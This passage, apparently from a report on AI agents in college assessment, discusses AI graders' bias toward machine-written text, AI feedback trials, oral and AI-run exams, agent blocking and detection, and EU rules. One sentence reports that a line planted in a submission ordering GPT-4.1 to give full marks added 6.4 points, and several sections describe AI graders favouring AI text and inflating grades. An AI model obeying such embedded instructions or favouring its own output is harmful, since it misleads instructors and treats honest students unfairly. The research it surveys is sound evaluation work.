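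Newer models may have a similar weakness. The Cambridge team found that all three models it tested gave too much weight to length, vocabulary and sentence complexity. The studies conflict on length, though, because the older models that Mathew and colleagues tested graded short, underdeveloped essays more leniently than people did.

Gayed compared the model's scores for essays that human raters had placed in the same band. On a five-point scale, the model scored writers whose first language was German, French, Italian or Spanish 0.2 to 0.3 points higher than writers whose first language was Chinese, Japanese or Korean. It moved 52 percent of the European-language group's low-band essays up to a higher band, compared with 34 percent of the East Asian-language group's.

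The gap may reflect differences in essay quality rather than bias. The bands are broad, and if the European writers' essays tended to be near the top of each band, the model was right to score them higher. The mix of languages in the 480 training essays doesn't explain the gap, since Korean and Spanish writers contributed similar numbers and the model treated them in opposite ways. The human raters' original scores, which are finer than the bands, would settle the question, but the public data don't include them.

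### When AI marks AI's writing

AI-written essays may get high marks from AI because they are good or because the grader favours machine text. To separate the two, researchers need people to mark the same essays without knowing who wrote them. With invented averages:

| | Student essays | AI essays | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human markers | 60 | 66 | 6 |
| AI grader | 63 | 75 | 12 |

The AI grader gives student essays 3 points more than human markers do, which is simple leniency. It scores the AI essays 12 points above the student essays, but human markers also score them 6 points above, so only the remaining 6 points are evidence of bias. This subtraction, the same as in difference-in-differences, is valid only if the human markers' gap is the true one, and people may also overrate smooth prose.

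AI-written work can be better than students' work. At the University of Reading, unsuspecting markers gave AI-written exam answers about half a grade more than students' own. AI graders' extra preference for AI-written work, beyond any difference in quality, can also be small. At EPFL, GPT-4 marked AI-written answers, including its own, less than 3 percent higher than people did.

The clearest inflation comes from e-rater, a scoring program that measures features such as grammar, organisation and word choice and is not a language model. It belongs to ETS, the organisation behind the GRE, an American test for graduate school admission. *AI-assisted Writing* (Hao, 2026) reports that when ETS researchers gave e-rater GRE essays by several AI models, it scored them higher than trained human raters did. The original study, *AI-generated Essays* (2024), found a large gap for one model. Human raters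 gave 32 percent of its essays a score of 1, while e-rater gave 44 percent of them a score of 4.

Hao, who directs research at ETS, explains that the company trained e-rater on human essays, in which good grammar and clear paragraphs usually go with good reasoning. AI can produce the grammar and paragraphs without the reasoning. Hao maintains that AI has changed the assumptions behind e-rater and that e-rater itself isn't flawed. That judgment is generous, but the explanation is convincing and also applies to people who skim essays.

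For graders that are language models, the most striking result is also the hardest to interpret. Karjus and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write 20 twelfth-grade essays, using the exam's rubric rewritten as advice, and then had GPT-4.1 mark them. It gave 19 of them full marks and the other 26 out of 27. The same grader gave real students 18.2 on average, and human markers gave those students about 14. This is Sharples's 2022 demonstration with a score attached, and a student's agent could do the same wherever an instructor has posted the rubric. But no person marked the 20 essays, so nobody knows how many points they deserved. (Text inside a submission can also mislead an AI grader: a line ordering GPT-4.1 to give full marks added 6.4 points on average.)

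In *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great*, Chen, Haldar and colleagues (2026) compared AI ratings with human ones. They collected feedback on students' answers from teaching assistants and from OpenAI's o1, and three researchers rated all of it without knowing its source. When o1 rated the same feedback, it scored its own higher than the researchers had and the teaching assistants' lower. This is good evidence of bias, though the study tested only one model and only its ratings of feedback on student work.

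A model with self-preference bias may favour only its own writing or machine writing in general. The difference matters for instructors, because if each model favoured only itself, a college could avoid the bias by marking with a different company's model. In a 2025 study by Laurito and colleagues, five models chose between human and machine descriptions of the same products, research papers and films. Żatuchin reanalysed nearly 22,000 of these choices in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026). Every model, whichever company made it, chose GPT-4's product descriptions over the human ones 77 to 95 percent of the time, while people chose them 36 percent of the time. Models favoured their own text over other models' text by only about 2 percentage points, which could be due to chance.

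These were older models choosing between short descriptions, and the preference was weaker for research papers than for products. Still, the study suggests that switching to another company's model for grading would do little to help a student who writes without AI. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) found that models preferred résumés they had written over equivalent human ones, even after controlling for quality, and that larger models did so more strongly. This is consistent with the earlier study, since a general preference for AI-written text would produce the same result.

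The cause may be familiarity. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (Inoshita, Omura and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Wataoka and colleagues that GPT-4 gives higher scores to text that a language model can easily predict. Machine text and conventional human prose both tend to be predictable in this way, which may be why slang and unusual phrasing receive lower marks.

If a grader adds 6 points to machine-written essays, a student who earns 68 without AI will rank below a classmate who submits an AI essay that people would mark at 63. The effect may be worst for students writing in a second language, because they could lose marks for their phrasing, and having AI rewrite the essay would remove that penalty and add the bonus. In the game between student and instructor, if delegating earns the student a bonus of 2 under AI grading, the chance of a human reader must be at least 80 percent,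 up from two-thirds, to make honest work worthwhile.

### Whether AI feedback helps students learn

AI is better at writing comments than at assigning marks. In Chen and colleagues' blind ratings, o1's feedback averaged 8.5 out of 10. The nine teaching assistants ranged from 6.0 to 9.6, and only two scored higher than o1. Students in that course normally learned only whether their answers were right and saw some sample answers, so AI feedback would have been a clear improvement.

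Good comments don't necessarily produce learning, however. Chen and colleagues summarise four randomised trials that tested students again on new work:

| Students | AI commented on | Comparison group got | Result on later work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 459 secondary students in Germany | Essays in English | No feedback | 0.13 SD better, which could be chance |
| 248 programming students | Errors that stop a program running | Standard error messages | Same scores, but finished in 27 minutes instead of 33 |
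| 257 programming students | The same kind of errors | Standard error messages | Almost no difference |
| 269 trainee teachers in Germany | Their judgement of a classroom case | One expert text for everyone | Slightly better reasons, no better decisions |

Two of the trials also found a benefit while students had the feedback. The German secondary students improved their drafts by 0.19 SD more than those who revised without comments, and the 257 programmers got slightly higher scores until the feedback stopped. Similarly, GPT Tutor's hints in the Turkish maths experiment raised practice scores but barely changed exam scores.

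Inoshita and colleagues cite a more favourable trial of 150 Chinese university students. Those with ChatGPT finished with higher writing scores than a group with older feedback software and a group with neither. But the ChatGPT group also became less optimistic about the writers they could become in English. The scores are good evidence of learning only if the students wrote the final essays without ChatGPT.

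All of these trials used models that are now old, and none tested students later to compare the effects of AI comments with those of a teacher's individual comments. The trials support using AI for feedback that nobody would otherwise write, but they don't show what students lose when AI feedback replaces a teacher's.

### When no person will read the work

Students may write differently if they know that no person will read their work. The University of Cambridge reports that many students in the study's focus groups would feel cheated by an AI marker, while staff feared that motivation could suffer. These are opinions about a hypothetical, and the researchers didn't measure effort. In the German school trial, students who got AI feedback were 0.36 SD more motivated to write again, but the comparison group got no feedback.

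Students don't seem to object to the comments themselves. When the Cambridge team cut the AI's feedback to the length of the examiners', staff and students found it hard to tell the two apart, and some liked the AI's feedback less only after learning its source. Any effect on students' effort may therefore depend on who or what they think is reading their work, and a label such as Canvas's "AI-Assisted" could matter more than the quality of the feedback.

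Before their exam, AlGhamdi's students chose whether the agent or AlGhamdi would mark their paper. Those who chose the agent had the right to a full human regrade at any time and for any reason. Of the 76 who sat the exam, 60 chose the agent, 13 refused it, and three never returned the form.

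## Courses that changed their assessment, and what the changes achieved

AlGhamdi's agent marked answers that students had handwritten in an exam, so the work was at least their own. Where students do most of their work at home, instructors first need a way to find out what they can do. Some instructors now assess students in a supervised room or through a conversation. Others have stopped marking homework for correctness, or use software that they hope will keep agents out.

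### A redesign at Carnegie Mellon

In September 2026, Kästner described the redesign of his Carnegie Mellon course on machine-learning software, after AI agents had become able to complete all of its original assignments. The course usually has 100 to 170 students, and its content is almost unchanged. Outside the written and oral exams, students may use AI however they like and don't have to disclose it.

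Students used to write a reflection after nearly every assignment, on topics such as what had been difficult or how their team could work better. Kästner dropped these reflections after finding no way, other than hiding the rubric, to explain what a good answer needed without also enabling a language model to write one. Now each student books a 15-minute meeting with a teaching assistant after every assignment. Students see sample questions in advance and can prepare answers with AI, but the teaching assistant asks follow-up questions. The meeting is graded pass or fail and is worth 20 percent of the assignment's points. Quite a few students fail the first time, but they can try again without losing points.

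The syllabus for CMU's *Machine Learning in Production* (2026) allows students to copy someone else's solution to a weekly lab, but each student must individually explain it to a teaching assistant.

The syllabus gives 25 percent of the grade to two midterms, 10 percent to labs, 35 percent to individual assignments and 30 percent to a group project. Students can swap part of the midterm weight for class participation. The midterms, the labs and the meetings' share of the individual assignments make up about 42 percent of the grade, and that part depends on what students can do in front of somebody. Because the grade boundaries are high, a student who let an agent earn all of the other 58 points would still need 17 of the 42 for a C, 28 for a B and 38 for an A.

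Kästner thinks the teaching practices the course gave up matter more than its new design. Research on teaching favours frequent small assessments with feedback over a few big exams, but small assessments are also the easiest to delegate to AI, so the course now relies more on exams. Students could also redo a limited number of assignments to win back lost points. Kästner came to feel that some were submitting AI output without thinking, waiting for the graders to list its faults, and then fixing only those, so that the teaching assistants were in effect debugging the AI's work. Students who redo an assignment now get back only 90 percent of the points they would have regained, so a student who improves from 80 to 100 ends up with 98.

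Student groups have also started giving in-class discussion questions to a model. Requiring answers on paper could stop this, but it would mean more grading, slower feedback and more stress. Kästner prefers to keep low-stakes practice even if some students abuse it. Kästner accepts that some will pass without learning much, because the alternative, as Kästner knew it from studying in Germany, was mostly optional homework and one exam that decided the whole grade, with failure and dropout rates of 50 to 80 percent.

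The failed first meetings suggest that the conversations reveal something the submitted work doesn't. They don't show whether students also learn more. Kästner mentions that Stanford is apparently testing the same kind of meeting in a controlled experiment this autumn, which could help answer that question.

### What oral exams cost

The usual objection to oral exams is the time they take. *Explain Your Code* (Sarne, Sagi and Ben Zion, 2026) cites an introductory computing course in which 21 staff gave 628 students two five-minute oral exams each, which took about 180 staff hours. The exams themselves account for about 105 of those hours, and other work took the remaining 75 or so. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (Challen and Zilles, 2026) cites a course that spent 20 hours of exam week on oral exams for 40 students.

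For a class of 150, these rates give the following estimates:

| Format | Basis for the estimate | Staff hours |
|---|---|---|
| Two five-minute oral exams | 180 hours for 628 students | 43 |
| One oral final | 20 hours for 40 students | 75 |
| One 25-minute exam with two examiners | Examining time only | 125 |
| A 15-minute meeting after each of four individual assignments | Meeting time only, no retries | 150 |

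The last row is closest to Kästner's design. The Carnegie Mellon course has eight teaching assistants, so that workload comes to about 19 hours each over a semester. They also no longer have to read the reflections. An instructor working alone might manage the workload in the first row but probably not the last.

Shorter oral exams save instructors time but reveal less about what students understand. *Oral exams in introductory statistics class with non-native English speakers* (2024) describes a ten-minute midterm with four questions, in which the instructor had to rush on before probing anybody's answers. A 30-minute final felt extremely long, and many students still ran out of time, so the instructor replaced it with a written exam.

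Examiners also differ in how strict they are. Challen and Zilles cite a British clinical exam for doctors in which these differences changed about one pass-or-fail result in 25. Examiners can reduce the problem by reading from a script, but then they lose much of the freedom to follow up an interesting or suspicious answer.

Kästner's solution is to let students retry, so a strict assistant makes them lose time but no points. If an assistant wrongly fails one in five prepared students, only one in 25 will fail both the first attempt and a retry. But if the assistant also wrongly passes one in five unprepared students, 36 percent of them will pass within two attempts and 49 percent within three, assuming they never prepare better. Retries therefore work best with strict examiners, and Kästner encourages the assistants to set high standards.

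It is less clear whether live assessment is fair to all students. Challen and Zilles describe courses of several hundred students in which all demographic groups responded positively to oral exams and stress fell after the first one. But the University of Georgia's *Assessment in Online Courses in the Age of AI Agents* (2026) warns that live assessment creates barriers for students who have disabilities, jobs or children, or who live in a different time zone. These are often the students who chose an online course because they couldn't come to campus.

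Written work can be supervised too. In ALEKS, students' unusual speed on word problems disappeared under proctoring. *How to teach in era of AI, grade inflation* (Lamb, 2026) reports that Amy Edmondson of Harvard Business School now gives students a page or two about a business problem in class, without technology, because they had been running the longer cases through ChatGPT and arriving with superficial knowledge. This makes students do the analysis themselves, but one class period is too short for an argument that takes weeks to develop. A conversation about a long project can test both the students' own analysis and their ability to develop a long argument, which is the main reason to spend resources on it.

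### When an AI examiner asks the questions

AI can take over the expensive part, the examiner's time. Three universities have tried this with real students:

| Trial | Students | Exam | AI cost per exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bar-Ilan University, Israel | 247 | Three typed questions about the student's own code, 16 minutes | At most $1.37 on average |
| University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign | 11 | Typed conversation, typically 19 to 30 minutes | $0.27 (median) |
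| New York University (NYU) | 73 | Spoken conversation, 22 or 30 minutes on average | $0.29 to $0.96, plus a voice subscription |

Without the subscription's free minutes, a half-hour exam at NYU's rate would cost about $3.40 per student, or about $510 for a class of 150. That is far less than the cost of 125 hours of staff time, though somebody still has to write the exam and check doubtful results.

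The Bar-Ilan trial is the largest, and its marks counted toward students' grades. Students in an operating systems course wrote programs at home, using AI if they wanted, then sat in a recorded room with no human examiner present. An AI examiner asked each student about specific lines of their own program and made later questions harder or easier depending on the answers. A second AI agent graded the conversation without direct access to the code, and a third graded the code without seeing the conversation. The conversation counted for 75 percent of the final mark.

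At Bar-Ilan, marks for the programs and the conversations were almost uncorrelated (−0.07). Conversation marks had a correlation of 0.42 with students' overall degree grades, but an instructor who had marked only the programs would have learned very little about who was doing well in the degree. In the experiment by Balepur and colleagues, too, questions about the code distinguished between students when the quality of the code no longer did.

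This is encouraging, but a correlation with other grades doesn't show that the examiner measured understanding. Students who explain themselves quickly and clearly in writing probably do better in both. Sarne and colleagues have not yet compared the system's marks with those of human examiners. In one of their own examples, a student couldn't explain a basic command in their program, contradicted what the code did, and then said they hadn't written the line. The system gave the conversation a generous 69 out of 100. If the code had earned 95, the final mark would have been 76. The system reported the case to staff, but doubts about who wrote the code never affect the mark.

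At NYU, an AI voice questioned business students about their projects and a case from the course. Ipeirotis and Rizakos (2026), in *Scalable and Personalized Oral Assessments Using Voice AI*, had three language models grade each transcript, read each other's reasoning, and grade again. In the first class, all three initially gave the same score on only 29 percent of the criteria, but they agreed on 74 percent in the second round. The agreement alone doesn't show whether the models corrected real mistakes or simply followed one another. The instructor's own marks were close to those of the most lenient model. After reading the evidence the stricter models had quoted, the instructor accepted most of their deductions, but this check was informal and the instructor had already seen the models' arguments.

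Several faults appeared only in use. In the first class, 31 percent of the turns in which the examiner asked something contained two or more separate questions. Told to choose at random from eight cases, it picked the same one in six of its first seven exams, so students could have warned each other what was coming. It also spoke in a copy of a professor's voice, taken from a conference speech, and one student's entire suggestion was "Make it less mean." The second class had a calmer voice, cases drawn by ordinary software, and fewer stacked questions:

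| Students who agreed | First class | Second class |
|---|---|---|
| It tested my actual understanding | 70% | 66% |
| The examiner was fair | 33% | 56% |
| It was more stressful than a written exam | 83% | 63% |

About two-thirds of students thought the exam measured what it should, but more than half in each class still preferred a written one.

The Illinois trial shows that testing an AI examiner on simulated students can miss faults in its grading. Before using their examiner, Challen and Zilles tried it on 11 simulated students, some honest and some trying to trick it. They invented a scientific procedure for the exam to cover, because a language model playing an ignorant student might reveal what it knew about a real one. The examiner passed all 619 checks. It then gave its top grade to 20 of 40 attempts by real people, while another model that read the finished transcripts gave that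 grade to only two. The examiner had been giving students credit for ideas it had supplied in its own questions. The simulated students had not included one who knows the answer but needs prompting for every piece of it.

The two researchers then graded ten transcripts themselves and agreed exactly on six, so their grades were not a very reliable standard either. The instructor had read none of the transcripts during the semester, which is understandable because the attempts were voluntary and ungraded. If the grades had counted, students would have received inflated ones from an examiner nobody was checking.

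An AI examiner doesn't create an AI-to-AI loop as long as the student answers the questions, but this is difficult to guarantee at home. Challen and Zilles warn that outside a proctored room, nothing prevents students from passing questions to another AI. Ipeirotis and Rizakos, whose students recorded themselves at home, accept that they can't fully prevent live coaching. The University of Georgia's handout on a prototype examiner is too optimistic in claiming that a student who delegates to another AI couldn't get through the conversation without understanding the material. A supervised room solves most of this problem. At the end of the Illinois course, students took the exam under a proctor on the university's locked-down computers, and nobody had to examine them one at a time.

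### Homework without marks for correctness

Richard Borcherds, a mathematician at the University of California, Berkeley, now gives students credit for handing in homework on time, whether or not it is right. He argues that marking for correctness gives students a huge incentive to use AI and "penalizes students for honesty" (Greenwood, 2026, *Berkley Professor stops grading homework over AI*). He calls the new arrangement "not a very good system" but has nothing better.

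Giving credit regardless of correctness is easy to implement and removes an injustice, because a student who struggles honestly to a wrong answer no longer loses points to a classmate who copied a right one. However, students can still submit AI's answers for the same credit, so the policy's success depends on whether they choose to do the work themselves.

The effort model from earlier suggests that students who get credit just for completing work need another reason to learn. If a student gets nothing for quality, each unit of effort is worth only the knowledge it produces. The student chooses r = 1 and w = 1 and gains knowledge of 2, the same as if AI had written the essay. If an exam then makes each unit of knowledge worth twice as much to the student, they choose r = 2 and w = 2, and knowledge rises to 4, not far below the original 5. In the model, completion credit only removes the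 reward for cheating, and the exam motivates the learning.

Real students are less far-sighted. In the Chinese county that Strömberg and colleagues studied, exams decided where students could go to high school or university, yet about half of the established AI users seemed to have fully outsourced their homework. Even an important exam was evidently too distant to make them practise. Kästner remembers something similar at German universities, although the high dropout rates there had other causes too.

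The results were more hopeful in a small Illinois course, where the 11 students made 41 attempts at the AI conversations even though none counted towards a grade. But the students had chosen a seminar about AI, and the conversations were new. In a larger trial of a similar tool, Socratic Mind, which Sarne and colleagues describe, 147 of 579 students never attempted an optional assignment even though it carried extra credit.

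None of these cases directly tests Borcherds's policy. A department with several sections of the same course could test it by marking homework for correctness in randomly chosen sections and for completion in the others, then giving every section the same proctored exam. Short weekly quizzes in class might also help, because students who couldn't do the problems they had handed in would find out within days. The quizzes take some class time but restore part of the practice and feedback that a single final exam can't provide.

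### Secure and open tasks at Sydney

The University of Sydney uses a similar division in assessment across the university. Its "two-lane" scheme separates secure assessments, which students take under supervision, from open ones, in which they may use AI. The secure assessments are meant to establish what students can do, and the open ones are for learning, including learning to work with AI. The scheme doesn't ban AI from unsupervised work, where the university can't enforce a ban.

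The division is sensible, but combining the two lanes into one final grade can undo it. Suppose each counts for half, and AI helps everybody get 90 on the open tasks. A student with 80 on the secure tasks finishes with 85, and one with 40 finishes with 65. The gap between them shrinks from 40 points to 20, and the second student passes if the pass mark is 50. Requiring students to pass the secure tasks separately would prevent this.

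Open tasks can also include more than unsupervised homework. Yao describes a first-year writing course in which students do some writing without AI, map their sources, get AI feedback in a workshop, and explain in a note or meeting which suggestions they rejected. If a student submits a polished essay but barely understands its sources, Yao recommends starting with a conversation instead of an accusation. The course design gives students a reason to read their sources, but someone has to set and mark more tasks.

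A fair evaluation of the Sydney scheme would compare results on similar secure tasks over several years, before and after the change. It couldn't rely on misconduct figures, because cases should fall as soon as a university permits AI in open tasks. If students did as well or better on the secure tasks, the open tasks were still giving them useful practice. Worse results would mean that students were learning less, even though the secure marks were still valid.

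### Blocking agents and detecting their text

These changes would be less urgent if colleges could keep agents out of their course websites. *Responding to the Threat of AI Agents in Pedagogy* (2026), from Canvas's competitor Blackboard, concedes that no LMS vendor can do this alone, because agents work through students' own accounts.

Blackboard wants the companies that make agents to adopt HTTP Message Signatures, a proposed internet standard. An agent would attach a cryptographic signature to every request it sends to a website, which the website could check to identify the visitor as an agent. A college could then allow agents on some pages and block them on others. The MLA asked for similar cooperation in 2025.

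This would help identify well-known agents whose makers agree to take part. But a missing signature wouldn't prove that a student is present, because some makers may ignore the standard. Signatures could still make casual delegation less convenient, which matters if many students delegate mainly because the button is there. Blackboard doesn't expect technology to be enough and also recommends changing assignments.

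Detecting AI-written text after submission has a worse record. Ipeirotis and Rizakos cite an experiment in which untrained readers did no better than chance at recognising text by GPT-3, and brief training raised their accuracy to only about 55 percent. OpenAI withdrew its detector in July 2023 because of its low accuracy, and Vanderbilt University disabled Turnitin's the following month. Detectors and language models have changed a great deal since, so these decisions are a poor guide to current error rates.

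Even a low error rate can do a lot of harm. Suppose, for illustration, that AI wrote 200 of 1,000 essays, and a detector catches 80 percent of them while wrongly flagging 1 percent of the rest. It flags 160 AI essays and 8 honest ones, so about one accusation in 21 is false. If it wrongly flags 5 percent, one accusation in five is false. Even at 1 percent, a student who writes 40 honest essays over a degree has about a 33 percent chance of being falsely flagged at least once, if the errors are independent. In practice, the errors may fall repeatedly on the same students because their natural style resembles a machine's.

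A student accused on the basis of a detector also can't do much to defend themselves, since there is usually no original to compare the essay with, unlike in plagiarism cases. A conversation about the essay lets the student show what they know. Instructors could reasonably use a flag to decide whom to talk to, provided that they never treat it as proof and also talk to some students at random.

### Rules on AI grading

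Legal rules mostly concern the use of AI in grading rather than in coursework. The European Union's AI Act classes systems intended to evaluate learning outcomes as high-risk, which would cover many AI graders in schools and universities. Makers must manage the risks, document the systems, and design them so that a person can oversee them. Institutions that use them must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority.

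These duties will not apply until December 2, 2027, because an amending law postponed them from August 2, 2026, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) says that the delay covers education, although not every AI system used there counts as high-risk. For example, the Act's preamble describes a tool that checks a teacher's finished grades for departures from the teacher's usual pattern, and such a tool may escape the strictest rules. The Cambridge researchers' proposed second marker is similar but gives its own marks, so it might not escape them.

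England's exam regulator, Ofqual, was stricter. In 2024 it said that using AI as the sole marker of a student's work would not comply with its rules, which cover qualifications such as GCSEs and A levels but not university degrees.

Rules like these can protect students from AI marking errors only if the person in charge looks at the work. An instructor who approves 90 suggested marks in ten minutes may formally meet a requirement for human involvement. Regulators could test for this by occasionally inserting essays with obviously wrong marks and checking whether anyone corrects the marks.

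### Protecting grades, learning or both

A response protects grades if it produces evidence that an agent couldn't have supplied. It protects learning if it gives students a reason to practise, early enough for the practice to help. Few responses clearly do both:

| Response | Protects grades? | Protects learning? |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised exam at the end of a course | Yes | Partly; students may delegate until it is too late |
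| Conversation after each assignment | Largely, if examiners are strict | Probably |
| AI examiner in a supervised room | Probably, but nobody has compared it rigorously with human examiners | Probably, if it happens often |
| AI examiner at home | Weakly | Only for students who answer for themselves |
| Credit for completing homework | No, but it does less to reward cheating | Only with another reason to do the work |
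| Secure and open tasks | Yes, if students must pass the secure part | Depends on the open tasks |
| Blocking and detection | A little | A little, by making delegation less convenient |
| Human oversight of AI grading | Yes, against grading errors but not delegated work | Indirectly, if students know that somebody reads their work |

The case is strongest for regular conversations with students about their own work, because students have to understand each assignment soon after handing it in. But explaining a program is easier than writing one, so a student could have an agent write the code, study it for an hour, and pass the meeting without learning to write a program from scratch. If a course aims to teach that skill, instructors also need to watch students write programs.

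The better responses also tend to take more staff time, which may lead instructors to use AI themselves. The University of Georgia's handout recommends oral checkpoints, portfolios and staged projects to deal with students' agents. It acknowledges that several of the stronger methods take longer to assess, then advises instructors to have AI score batches of submissions and draft the feedback, and to check the results before using them. The handout doesn't show whether instructors at Georgia follow this advice, but it does show how students' use of AI could lead instructors to use more of it, even when they and the university are trying to protect learning.
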